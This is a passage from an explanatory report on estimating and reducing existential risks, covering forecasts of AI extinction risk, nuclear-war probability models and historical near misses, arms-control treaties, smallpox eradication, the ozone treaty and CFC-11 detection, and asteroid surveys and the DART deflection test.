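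The apparent fall may reflect a prediction that the world will become safer, or uncertainty about a constant rate, which also makes the expected rate fall over time. Both probably contribute, since the forecasting teams disagreed about the time of perils hypothesis. The question also defined humans biologically, so a forecaster who expected digital descendants to replace people peacefully might have answered with an early date, though Bostrom and Ord would not necessarily count such a replacement as a catastrophe. Each median can come from a different person, so these curves may not match what any one participant believed.

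A survey on AI after the tournament asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200, so they expected more of the danger to come in the twenty-second century than in this one. The experts gave 6% and 7%, which is closer to treating AI as a transition risk, with most of the danger over by 2100.

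### How estimates have moved since 2022

AI has advanced faster than the participants expected. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed the 38 questions whose answers were known by then. AI systems had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July of that year. Superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% probability, and experts had given it 8.6%.

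This is only weak evidence for the experts' higher estimates of extinction risk. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual participants did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change. Short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. However, the faster progress does make the forecasts that assume advanced AI more relevant than the unconditional ones, and the superforecasters' estimates were more than four times as high when they assumed advanced AI.

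The longest comparable series comes from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions. The forum post *some global catastrophic risk estimates* records the Metaculus estimate for extinction caused by AI as 1.56% in June 2022 and 3.39% in September 2023. By March 2026, according to Growiec and Prettner, the mean forecast for extinction or near-extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5%, with AI accounting for about three percentage points. The AI estimate roughly doubled within fifteen months and then seems to have changed little during more than two years of rapid progress, although the later figure may not come from the same question. Spread evenly, 5% by 2100 is about 0.07% a year.

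Surveys of AI researchers give higher numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the answers to one question in a large 2023 survey, about the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The audience at a Harvard University event, asked a similar question for the 2026 study before the event began, gave a mean of 50.5%. The difference is weak evidence of a change over time, since people who attend such an event are likely to be worried already.

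The question about permanent loss of control had no deadline, so nobody can convert the answers into an annual rate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that many experts give estimates without stating a period, and that they mean different things by "doom". It cites a version of the question with a 100-year limit, to which AI researchers gave a mean probability of 14.4%, or 0.16% a year if spread evenly.

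Risk estimates depend more on who is asked than on when. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, those least familiar with basic AI safety ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may raise people's estimates, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them.

### What the numbers can support

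These estimates are fairly good evidence of what informed people believe and which dangers they rank highest. Ord and the superforecasters both put AI above nuclear war and nuclear war above natural events. Their ratios differ, although Hadshar writes that they agree. Ord's figure for AI is 100 times his figure for nuclear war, while the superforecasters' figure for AI is only about five times theirs.

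The numbers are much weaker as measurements of very small probabilities. When the institute asked members of the public for odds instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by about six orders of magnitude. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less easily swayed. This is plausible, but nobody had tested it in the tournament. Participants may write either 0.01% or 0.0001% to mean "extremely unlikely", but the annual rates for the years before 2030 depend entirely on the difference between those figures.

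Even if the superforecasters' 1% for 2100 is exactly right, the cumulative risk by 3100 still depends on how the annual rate changes after 2100. The cumulative risk is 1.1% if the rate drops to 1 in 870,000, 14% if it stays at the 0.014% implied for the late twenty-first century, and 54% if it grows from that level by another 0.014 percentage points each century.

Alfredo Sepulveda-Jimenez reaches the same conclusion with a much fuller analysis in a 2026 paper on the chance of an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation within 1,000 years. He compares three models of the hazard. The first includes a time of perils. In the second, the world moves at random between conditions with different risks, and in the third, the risk depends on how technological capability and governance develop. He takes the natural rate from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' bound and fits the models to the tournament's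 forecasts for 2100.

The median probability of collapse ranges from about 1% to about 49% across the models, equivalent to constant rates of roughly 0.001% and 0.07% a year. Almost all of that spread comes from the choice of model structure, and it is wider than the uncertainty within any one model. The models estimate collapse but the forecasts are for extinction, so Sepulveda-Jimenez includes a parameter to convert one into the other. The data barely constrain this parameter, which stays close to its initial value after fitting.

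## Nuclear weapons: arms reduction and its reversal since 1945

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of a human-made danger that might end civilisation. The United States dropped two on Japan in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949. In the 77 years since that test, rival nuclear powers have never fought a nuclear war. For most of that time they have negotiated limits on their arsenals, and the results are evidence of how far people can reduce such a danger and how long the reductions last.

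### How little a clean record proves

If the annual probability of nuclear war had been 1% since 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been 46%. At 0.1% a year, it would have been 93%. The absence of nuclear war so far would be unsurprising at either rate, but the chance of one over the next century is 63% at the higher rate and 9.5% at the lower. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about one third.

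The record is evidence against much higher rates. At 10% a year, the chance of 77 years without nuclear war would be about 1 in 3,000. By the usual 95% standard, though, the record shows only that the average rate was below about 3.8% a year, and lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without nuclear war. Survivor bias is a smaller problem here than in the fossil record, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors who could record them.

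### Two estimates of the annual probability

Engineers estimate the risk of a disaster that has never happened by breaking it into smaller failures and multiplying their probabilities. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, applied this method to nuclear deterrence in 2008. His course handout, Stanford University's *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explains the calculation, which covers only wars that begin with a crisis over Cuba:

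1. Between 1960 and 2010, three events could have started such a crisis: the deployment of American missiles in Turkey, President Reagan's threat in the 1980s to blockade Cuba again, and American plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. That is a rate of 6% a year.
2. Only the missiles in Turkey led to a crisis, so the crisis rate is a third of that, or 2% a year.
3. Hellman put the chance that a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, which gives 0.2% to 1% a year.
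4. He put the chance that this first use grows into full-scale war at 10% to 50% as well, which gives 0.02% to 0.5% a year.

Hellman calls this range a lower bound because it leaves out every other cause of war. But he used his own judgement to estimate the last two steps, and if those estimates are too high, the risk from all causes could still be below his range.

A later chapter, Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, puts the risk of a major nuclear war from any cause at about 1% a year, within a range of a third of a percent to 3%. He settles on 1% because he considers 10% too high, given 66 years of deterrence without a nuclear war, and 0.1% too low. At 0.1%, current policies could continue for about a thousand years before such a war. He would expect 15 crises like the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in that time, and thinks at least one would probably end in war.

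One such crisis in 66 years is a rate of about 1.5% a year. President Kennedy put the odds of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two, which would make the annual risk of war from such crises 0.5% to 0.8%. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put the odds at one in 100, which would make the annual risk 0.015%, up to 50 times lower.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, study a different route to war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and launches a counterattack. They use a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that would produce a disaster. From 1977 to 1983, American warning staff held between 43 and 255 low-level conferences a year about possible missile launches. Each year, either none or two of these alarms reached the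 next level. The model multiplies these rates by the chance that an alarm reaches the country's leaders and by the chance that they launch. It assumes that weaker evidence is enough during a crisis. The researchers ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain number from a range.

The median result is 0.9% a year, and 90% of the results fall between 0.02% and 7%. If leaders would believe an alarm only during a crisis, the median drops to 0.3%.

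The range is wide partly because there is almost no evidence about the last step, the decision to launch. The researchers knew of only one false alarm that made a leader consider an immediate launch. In 1995, Russia's warning system picked up a Norwegian research rocket that looked like a possible American missile, and Russia's leaders chose not to respond. The researchers' method starts by treating every launch probability from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then updates each time leaders hold back. After one such case, the average launch probability is one in three.

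This median is close to Hellman's 1%, but the similarity only weakly supports either estimate. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman's work, and they estimated the risk from only one of the causes of war that his figure covers in full.

### Nuclear war and existential catastrophe

These estimates are for nuclear war, and most nuclear wars would probably not be existential catastrophes. Barrett and colleagues note that a war using much of the American and Russian arsenals could reduce food production for years, and might lead to the collapse of civilisation or even extinction. Hellman cites studies of a war between India and Pakistan, which together have about 300 weapons. In these studies, ash and dust block the sunlight that crops need and up to a billion people die, which would still leave most of humanity alive.

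The annual rate of existential catastrophe from nuclear war is the annual chance of a nuclear war multiplied by the chance that the war permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Ord puts the risk of such a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 over a century. If the chance of war is 1% a year, his figure implies that about one war in 630 would cause an existential catastrophe. If the chance is 0.1% a year, it implies about one in 95.

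### Cuba, October 1962

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. He kept the discovery secret for about a week, and during that time he came to prefer a naval blockade, which he announced on 22 October.

The Americans did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. According to the Stanford University handout, Soviet leaders considered letting their commander there, General Issa Pliyev, use these weapons if American forces landed, but then ordered him not to. The order might not have prevented their use, since on 27 October Pliyev's deputies, unable to reach him, shot down an American U-2 spy plane without the permission they needed. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed four days earlier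 to attack any missile site that shot down a U-2, but he decided not to.

On the same day, another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect it. The American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, so the decision to use the first nuclear weapon could have fallen to a single pilot. The U-2 got away before the two groups of fighters met.

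That night the Soviet submarine B-59, which American forces had been pursuing, had to surface because its batteries were exhausted. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2022), a research centre in Washington, has collected accounts of what followed. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above the submarine, shone searchlights at it and fired their cannon past it. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. He called for an urgent dive and told his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were only signalling. He called Savitsky back and calmed him, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

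This version comes from members of the crew and the commander of another submarine, none of whom witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov, who did witness it, described the American actions in a 1997 talk and said that a captain in that position could have dived and concluded that he was under attack. He did not say that Savitsky had called for the torpedo.

The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. American preparations for an invasion nevertheless continued, and peaked in mid-November.

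### The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow received a signal that the United States had launched a missile. Signals of four more launches followed. Relations between the two countries were already tense, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false because he reasoned that nobody would start a war with just five missiles.

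Sunlight reflected off high clouds into a Soviet satellite's sensors probably caused the false alarm, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). The satellite was watching an American missile field in Montana from a low angle, in line with the sun. The Soviet Union had put the satellite system into service only that year. The next year it apparently began using another satellite, over the Atlantic, to watch the same fields from a different angle, so that reflections could not cause a false alarm on both at once.

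The launch procedure described in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) casts doubt on the popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. The command posts of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff were all above Petrov's centre in the chain of command. If they had accepted the alarm, the country's top leaders would have held a conference call and could have issued a preliminary command, which would only have made it physically possible to transmit a launch order. The leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before giving the order itself.

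Chatham House, a British research institute, credits Petrov with calming a situation that could have led to a preliminary command. This is a smaller achievement, but still valuable. The system technically allowed a launch on warning alone, so nobody can be sure that frightened leaders would have followed the procedure.

### What near misses can show

Hellman compares each year of deterrence to a coin toss in which heads means war. A run of tails is weak evidence about how the coin is weighted, but a coin that teeters on its edge before landing on tails gives some warning. He gives the example of Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatal crashes until a burst tyre led to one in 2000. Its tyres had been failing at 10 to 100 times the rate for ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures had punctured a fuel tank, so anyone who had studied them could have seen the danger.

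This reasoning works well for the early steps towards war. Near misses show that sensors fail, that officers act without permission, and that leaders make decisions without knowing what weapons they face. They are much weaker evidence about the final decision to launch. Concorde's tyres had burst many times, but there has been only one Cuban missile crisis, and its peaceful end does not show how dangerous it was. The chance of peace was 99% if Bundy's odds were right, and at least 50% if Kennedy's were.

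Near misses are also hard to count. The count may be too low because governments hide them, as the submarine commanders did with the B-59 incident for almost 40 years. But it may overstate the danger by including alarms that later checks would have caught.

The same kind of fault can be far more dangerous under some launch procedures than under others. American computers once showed 2,200 Soviet missiles on their way. The Arms Control Association reports that Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was by his own account a minute from recommending retaliation when he learned that a simulation had got into the live warning system.

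Barrett and colleagues' model assumes that Soviet and Russian procedures resemble American ones. If Podvig is right that Moscow would wait for explosions before launching, roughly half of the risk in their model disappears. Podvig thinks the basic procedure has probably stayed the same since Soviet times, although Russia's published doctrine has explicitly allowed launch on warning since 2020.

### The cuts and the end of the treaties

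The world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. By January 2026 the total had fallen by about 83%, to 12,187, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Nearly all of the reduction was in American and Russian weapons.

Some of the cuts came from treaties. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and the START I treaty of 1991 required deep cuts in long-range weapons. Both countries also announced in 1991, without signing a treaty, that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons. The main treaties that limited the two arsenals have all since ended.

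| Treaty | What it limited | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) | Defences against long-range missiles | 1972–2002 | The US withdrew to build missile defences |
| INF | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | 1988–2019 | The US withdrew after accusing Russia of violations |
| START I | 6,000 long-range warheads per side | 1994–2009 | It expired, and New START followed in 2011 |
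| New START | 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed launchers per side | 2011–2026 | It expired without a replacement |

The longest-lived of these treaties lasted about 31 years, and Muñoz Morán suspects that few risk reductions last more than 50. The end of one agreement can also lead to the end of another. The day after the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an agreement to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles. Since the INF Treaty ended, Russia has deployed the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile of the kind the treaty banned, and has fired a conventionally armed version at Ukraine.

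New START was failing before it expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, though it promised to keep to the treaty's limits. Shortly after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal under which neither side would do anything drastic for six months while they talked.

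Russia and the United States reached no agreement in those six months. Russia had offered to keep to the limits if the United States did the same. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Washington wanted a better deal that included China, and by August the two governments were not discussing the matter. In late September, DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) reported that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, had said the talks were overdue.

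On 19 October, President Trump said he was willing to discuss nuclear disarmament with the Russian and Chinese leaders at a possible meeting in November, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Russia also wants future talks to take account of British and French weapons. An agreement that met both countries' demands would have to cover five arsenals, while New START covered two.

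The long decline in warheads may also be ending. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the number available for use rose by about 130 during 2025, to 9,745, and the number deployed on missiles and at aircraft bases by about 100, to 4,012. Part of the increase comes from revised estimates of Russian forces. The world total is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. They seem to be dismantling fewer each year, and new warheads may soon outnumber those dismantled. China added about 20 in 2025. These figures stop just before New START expired.

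### What outlasted the treaties

The most durable gains have been those that last even if the American and Russian governments stop agreeing. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia converted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, into fuel for American power stations. Anyone who wanted to use that uranium in a weapon would have to enrich it again.

Limits on deployed warheads are much easier to undo. More than 5,700 of the world's usable warheads are in storage, and the United States and Russia could load some of theirs onto existing missiles.

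Safer designs have also lasted. Early Soviet weapons had no locks to prevent unauthorised use, but both countries later added them. Each government has its own reasons to keep such locks, whatever its rival does. But Hellman expects governments to remove them if war seems imminent, so they may protect less in a crisis. The hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, has outlived all four treaties in the table. It costs little and does not limit either side's weapons.

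The limits and inspections have ended, and much of the information they provided is no longer available. Kristensen and Korda could once use official treaty declarations on American and Russian deployments, but now must rely on other public information and their own assessments. Britain no longer publishes the size of its arsenal, and France said in March 2026 that it would also stop. This secrecy gives rivals a reason to prepare for the worst, even if no government builds another warhead.

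### Why fewer warheads may not make war less likely

Cutting the world's arsenals from 70,000 warheads to 12,000 did not necessarily lower the annual chance of nuclear war. In Barrett and colleagues' model, that chance depends on false alarms, crises, alert levels and how long leaders have to decide. If the United States and Russia kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other was doing the same, leaders would have more time. The median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year with no warheads removed. Keeping both countries' forces on lower alert half the time would instead reduce it to 0.5%.

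Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads were still on high alert in January 2026, nearly all of them American or Russian. China is developing its own early-warning system, which could become another source of false alarms. Changes in policy can also affect the chance of war, even if the number of warheads stays the same. In 2024, Russia widened the circumstances in which it might use nuclear weapons. Soha's *Nga cảnh báo khoảng trống nguy hiểm* (2026) cites an NBC report that the Pentagon is studying a strategy that puts more emphasis on short-range nuclear weapons.

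Deep cuts could make war more likely. Podvig argues that the Soviet Union could wait for proof of an attack because it expected enough weapons to survive one. A Soviet document he cites estimated that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but that those could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. With a tenth as many launchers, the survivors could have destroyed only about eight targets, which would have given Soviet leaders more reason to launch early. *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk* points out that deterrence relies on the fear that any use of nuclear weapons might escalate into a catastrophe, so making the worst possible war less destructive might make leaders less afraid of starting one.

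Even so, the cuts may have greatly reduced existential risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of nuclear war stays at 1% a year, but smaller arsenals lower the chance of a war becoming an existential catastrophe from 1% to 0.1%. The annual existential risk then falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Over a thousand years, the cumulative risk falls from 9.5% to 1%, although the chance of avoiding nuclear war altogether is about 1 in 23,000 in both cases. If countries rebuilt their arsenals after the first century, the cumulative risk would be 8.7%, close to the 9.5% without any cuts.

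## Smallpox, ozone loss and asteroids: three risks reduced worldwide

The reductions in risk from smallpox and ozone loss have lasted longer than any of the main nuclear treaties, which limited weapons that governments still wanted and have all ended. Smallpox stopped spreading in 1978, and the treaty that protects the ozone layer has been in force since 1989. Astronomers have also found most of the large asteroids that could hit Earth and worked out that none of them will do so soon.

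Smallpox and ozone loss were not clearly existential risks even at their height, but impacts by very large asteroids were. The severe form of smallpox killed about 30% of the people who caught it, yet humanity lived with it for thousands of years. Ozone loss was newer and might have become much worse. In *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?*, Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which CFC use grew every year, and two-thirds of its ozone had gone by 2065. The extra ultraviolet light would have damaged crops and caused many cancers, but nobody has shown that it would have ended civilisation. By contrast, an asteroid about 10 kilometres across probably wiped out three-quarters of all species 66 million years ago.

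### Smallpox

In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign against smallpox, 10 to 15 million people a year were still catching the disease and about two million were dying of it. The virus was vulnerable because it infected only humans, it caused a visible rash, survivors did not go on carrying it, and one dose of vaccine protected people for years.

An outbreak shrinks when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. Suppose a patient would infect five people in a population with no immunity. If 80% of the population is immune, four of those five are protected and the outbreak stops growing. Vaccinating that many people was very hard in poor and crowded countries, so health workers increasingly searched for cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them.

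The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, in October 1977. After two more years of searching for cases, an expert commission certified that the disease was gone, and the World Health Assembly, which governs WHO, declared it eradicated in May 1980.

Natural smallpox infections therefore fell to zero, and they stay there without further work because every case has to come from existing virus, which now remains only in laboratories. By contrast, a country that has stopped measles from spreading must keep vaccinating, since travellers can bring the virus back from elsewhere.

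The last person known to have died of smallpox caught it from a laboratory. Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, worked on the floor above a laboratory that studied the virus. She fell ill in August 1978 and died in September. Her mother caught the disease from her but survived. An official inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled through the ventilation ducts, but a court later acquitted the university of breaking safety law, and nobody has established the route for certain.

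Most laboratories then destroyed their samples or gave them up. Since the mid-1980s only two places have officially held the virus, one in the United States and one in Russia, and WHO inspects both. The World Health Assembly has repeatedly put off destroying these stocks, partly because some scientists want live virus for testing drugs and vaccines. The official list has been incomplete. In 2014, workers clearing a storage room at the US National Institutes of Health found six forgotten vials from the 1950s, and at least two contained live virus. The Soviet Union had also secretly produced smallpox as a weapon.

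Eradication has also made any return of the virus more dangerous. Once smallpox had stopped killing people, countries ended routine vaccination because the vaccine itself occasionally caused deaths. Roughly two-thirds of the people now alive were born after 1980, and few of them have any immunity. An outbreak in a given year is far less likely than in 1967, but a virus that escaped even once could spread much further. Some governments therefore keep emergency stocks of vaccine, which they must replace as the doses age.

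In 2018 a Canadian team led by the virologist David Evans reported that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from manufactured DNA. Horsepox is not known to be a serious danger to people and was thought to have died out in nature. The team said it wanted to develop a better vaccine. Critics said the work showed how an eradicated virus might return without anyone stealing a sample. If so, destroying the two official stocks of smallpox would no longer guarantee that it was gone. Because scientists' knowledge of the virus outlasted the eradication campaign, part of the protection against smallpox now depends on DNA manufacturers checking what their customers order.

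### The ozone layer

The ozone layer absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams, drift up into it over several years. Sunlight breaks them apart there, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone. About 10% of the upper ozone layer had disappeared by the late 1990s, according to The Week's *What healing of the ozone layer means for climate crisis*.

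Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every country has since joined. It now covers nearly 100 chemicals, as Common Dreams' *UN Report Shows Ozone Layer Recovery Effort 'Sets a Precedent'* notes. Several features of the treaty help to explain why it has lasted:

- Each country cuts its production and use of the listed chemicals by fixed dates. Rich countries had to stop making CFCs for most purposes by 1996, and poorer ones by 2010.
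- Rich countries pay into a fund that helps poorer ones switch to substitutes.
- Members may not trade the listed chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so staying out was costly.
- Members can speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list without every parliament having to ratify a new agreement.

The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, reports that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. Once companies had built factories for the substitutes, few had much to gain from returning to the old chemicals. Nuclear arms control has no equivalent, because a government that gives up warheads gets no substitute that does the same job.

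#### How scientists caught the CFC-11 emissions

Some manufacturers did go back to CFCs. CFC-11 was once common in insulating foam. By 2010, its only legal emissions should have been leaks from old foam and equipment, which should have shrunk every year. In 2018 Stephen Montzka, a chemist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and his colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air had fallen only about half as fast since 2012 as in the decade before. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so somebody was probably making the gas in secret.

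Montzka's team could narrow down the source because air takes about a year to mix between the northern and southern hemispheres. The gap in CFC-11 levels between the hemispheres had widened, which pointed to a source in the north. Air samples from Hawaii that were rich in CFC-11 also contained other pollutants typical of eastern Asia.

A year later, Matthew Rigby and colleagues combined measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan, which are often downwind of China, with weather models that traced where the air had come from. They found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase coming from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. By then, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using the banned gas.

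The Chinese government responded with inspections and closures, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their level before the rise. Axios' *Earth's ozone layer recovery back on track* (2023) reports that a UN-backed scientific panel confirmed the fall, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Says Ozone Layer Slowly Healing, Hole to Mend by 2066* says emissions are back to the level scientists expect.

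This is probably the best example of a worldwide ban surviving serious cheating. But it took about six years for scientists to report the extra emissions, which they found by measuring the air because the countries' own reports showed nothing wrong. They traced 40% to 60% of the global rise, or possibly more, to eastern China, but no monitoring station was well placed to trace the rest.

#### How far the ozone layer has recovered

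CFCs last for decades in the atmosphere, so the ozone layer recovers slowly even when every country complies. The World Meteorological Organization's (WMO) *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 edition of a scientific assessment that WMO and the UN Environment Programme sponsor every four years. If countries keep their present policies, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The excess of ozone-depleting substances above Antarctica, compared with the level before the ozone hole appeared, has fallen by about a third since its peak in 2000, so most of it remains nearly four decades after the treaty.

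The executive summary of the next edition is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026), an ABC report in The Pulse of NH, gives a more recent estimate that the Antarctic hole will recover by the 2070s.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to the trend. The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in more than two decades, and WMO (2026) put its greatest shortfall of ozone at 36.7 million tonnes, against an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to unusual weather, which trapped a large area of cold air over the pole. Newman estimates that the same weather would have produced a hole up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger with the chemical levels of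 2000. The amount of chlorine in the air hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, so the difference between the two holes does not show how well the treaty is working.

#### What could slow or reverse the recovery

The biggest known leak of ozone-depleting chemicals is legal, because the treaty does not limit those that factories use as raw material (feedstock) for other products. Negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption was wrong. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports the paper's main findings, that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6% now escapes. Together, those two changes make emissions about 19 times what they would have been with a 0.5% leak from the amounts used in 2000. At current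 rates, these emissions would delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. The 2022 assessment's date of 2040 uses a different measure of recovery, so the length of the delay matters more here than the year.

Members could close this gap by tightening the rules, but the monitoring network is also shrinking. In September 2026, Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* reported a WMO warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. When the treaty's members met in Kigali that November, they discussed new stations in regions with poor coverage, mostly in the Global South, but could not agree on how to run them or on stronger measures against illegal trade. If a factory far from any station started making CFC-11 today, scientists might notice the global rise but be unable to tell which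 country it came from.

Funding for poorer countries has also fallen. The members agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, nearly half of it left over from earlier years. The previous three-year package was a record $965 million, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that the treaty's technical panel had estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, so the agreed sum covers between 41% and 57% of it. The Ozone Secretariat nevertheless calls the package adequate. Much of the money goes towards replacing hydrofluorocarbons, which warm the climate but do not destroy ozone, so a shortfall would not slow the ozone layer's recovery as much as its size suggests.

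Other dangers come from activities that barely existed in 1987. Down To Earth lists falling satellite debris and rockets re-entering the atmosphere. The 2022 assessment warned that spraying particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet could affect ozone. A treaty that lists particular chemicals doesn't automatically cover new ways of damaging the ozone layer.

### Asteroids

Nobody has made large asteroids less likely to hit Earth. What has changed is how much astronomers know about where they are going.

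In 1998 the US Congress asked NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across, and astronomers reached that target around 2011. To find asteroids, telescopes photograph the same patch of sky several times, and software picks out points of light that have moved. A few nights of observations give a rough orbit, and sightings over months or years make it precise enough to predict the asteroid's path for about a century.

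Ord's *The Precipice* estimates that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across hits Earth about once every 600,000 years, a 1 in 6,000 chance in an average century. Astronomers have found about 95% of these asteroids, and none of the known ones will hit Earth in the next hundred years. The remaining risk comes from the undiscovered 5%, so the estimate for this century falls to 5% of 1 in 6,000, or 1 in 120,000. For asteroids larger than 10 kilometres, which are the clearest existential danger, Ord puts the chance at less than 1 in 150 million.

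The search therefore cut the estimated risk twentyfold. If one of the asteroids had been on a collision course, the search would have raised the estimate to near certainty. Astronomers could not have known the result beforehand, and the search was valuable largely because it would have given decades of warning before an impact.

The asteroid 2024 YR4 is small, perhaps 60 metres across. In early 2025, astronomers' estimate of its chance of hitting Earth in 2032 rose to about 3%. Further observations narrowed down its path, and within days the estimate fell almost to zero.

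The catalogue is much less complete for smaller objects. Congress told NASA in 2005 to find 90% of those above 140 metres by 2020. At the end of 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half of an estimated 25,000. One of these could destroy a large city or devastate a region but would not threaten humanity as a whole. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, which released its first images in 2025, should find many more, and NASA plans to launch an infrared telescope, NEO Surveyor, in 2027 or soon after. In any survey, comets from the outer solar system may come into view only months or a few years before they arrive.

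#### Testing a deflection

Stopping an asteroid requires a way to deflect it as well as knowledge of its path. On 26 September 2022, NASA tested deflection by crashing its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) spacecraft, which had a mass of about 580 kilograms, into Dimorphos, an asteroid roughly 150 metres across that orbits a larger one called Didymos. Neither asteroid threatened Earth. NASA chose the pair because telescopes on Earth could time Dimorphos's orbit before and after the crash.

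Before the crash, Dimorphos took 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit. The crash shortened this by 33 minutes, give or take one minute. NASA had defined success as a change of at least 73 seconds. The asteroid's speed changed by about 2.7 millimetres a second. The impact threw rock backwards, which made the total push about 3.6 times what the spacecraft alone would have given.

Such a small change takes time to matter. If a separate asteroid of the same size were heading for Earth, a push of 2.7 millimetres a second along its path would also change the time it takes to orbit the sun, so the shift would grow with every orbit. As a rough rule, the asteroid would end up about three times as far off course as its change in speed alone suggests, or about 2,600 kilometres after ten years. Moving it by the radius of the Earth would take about 25 years.

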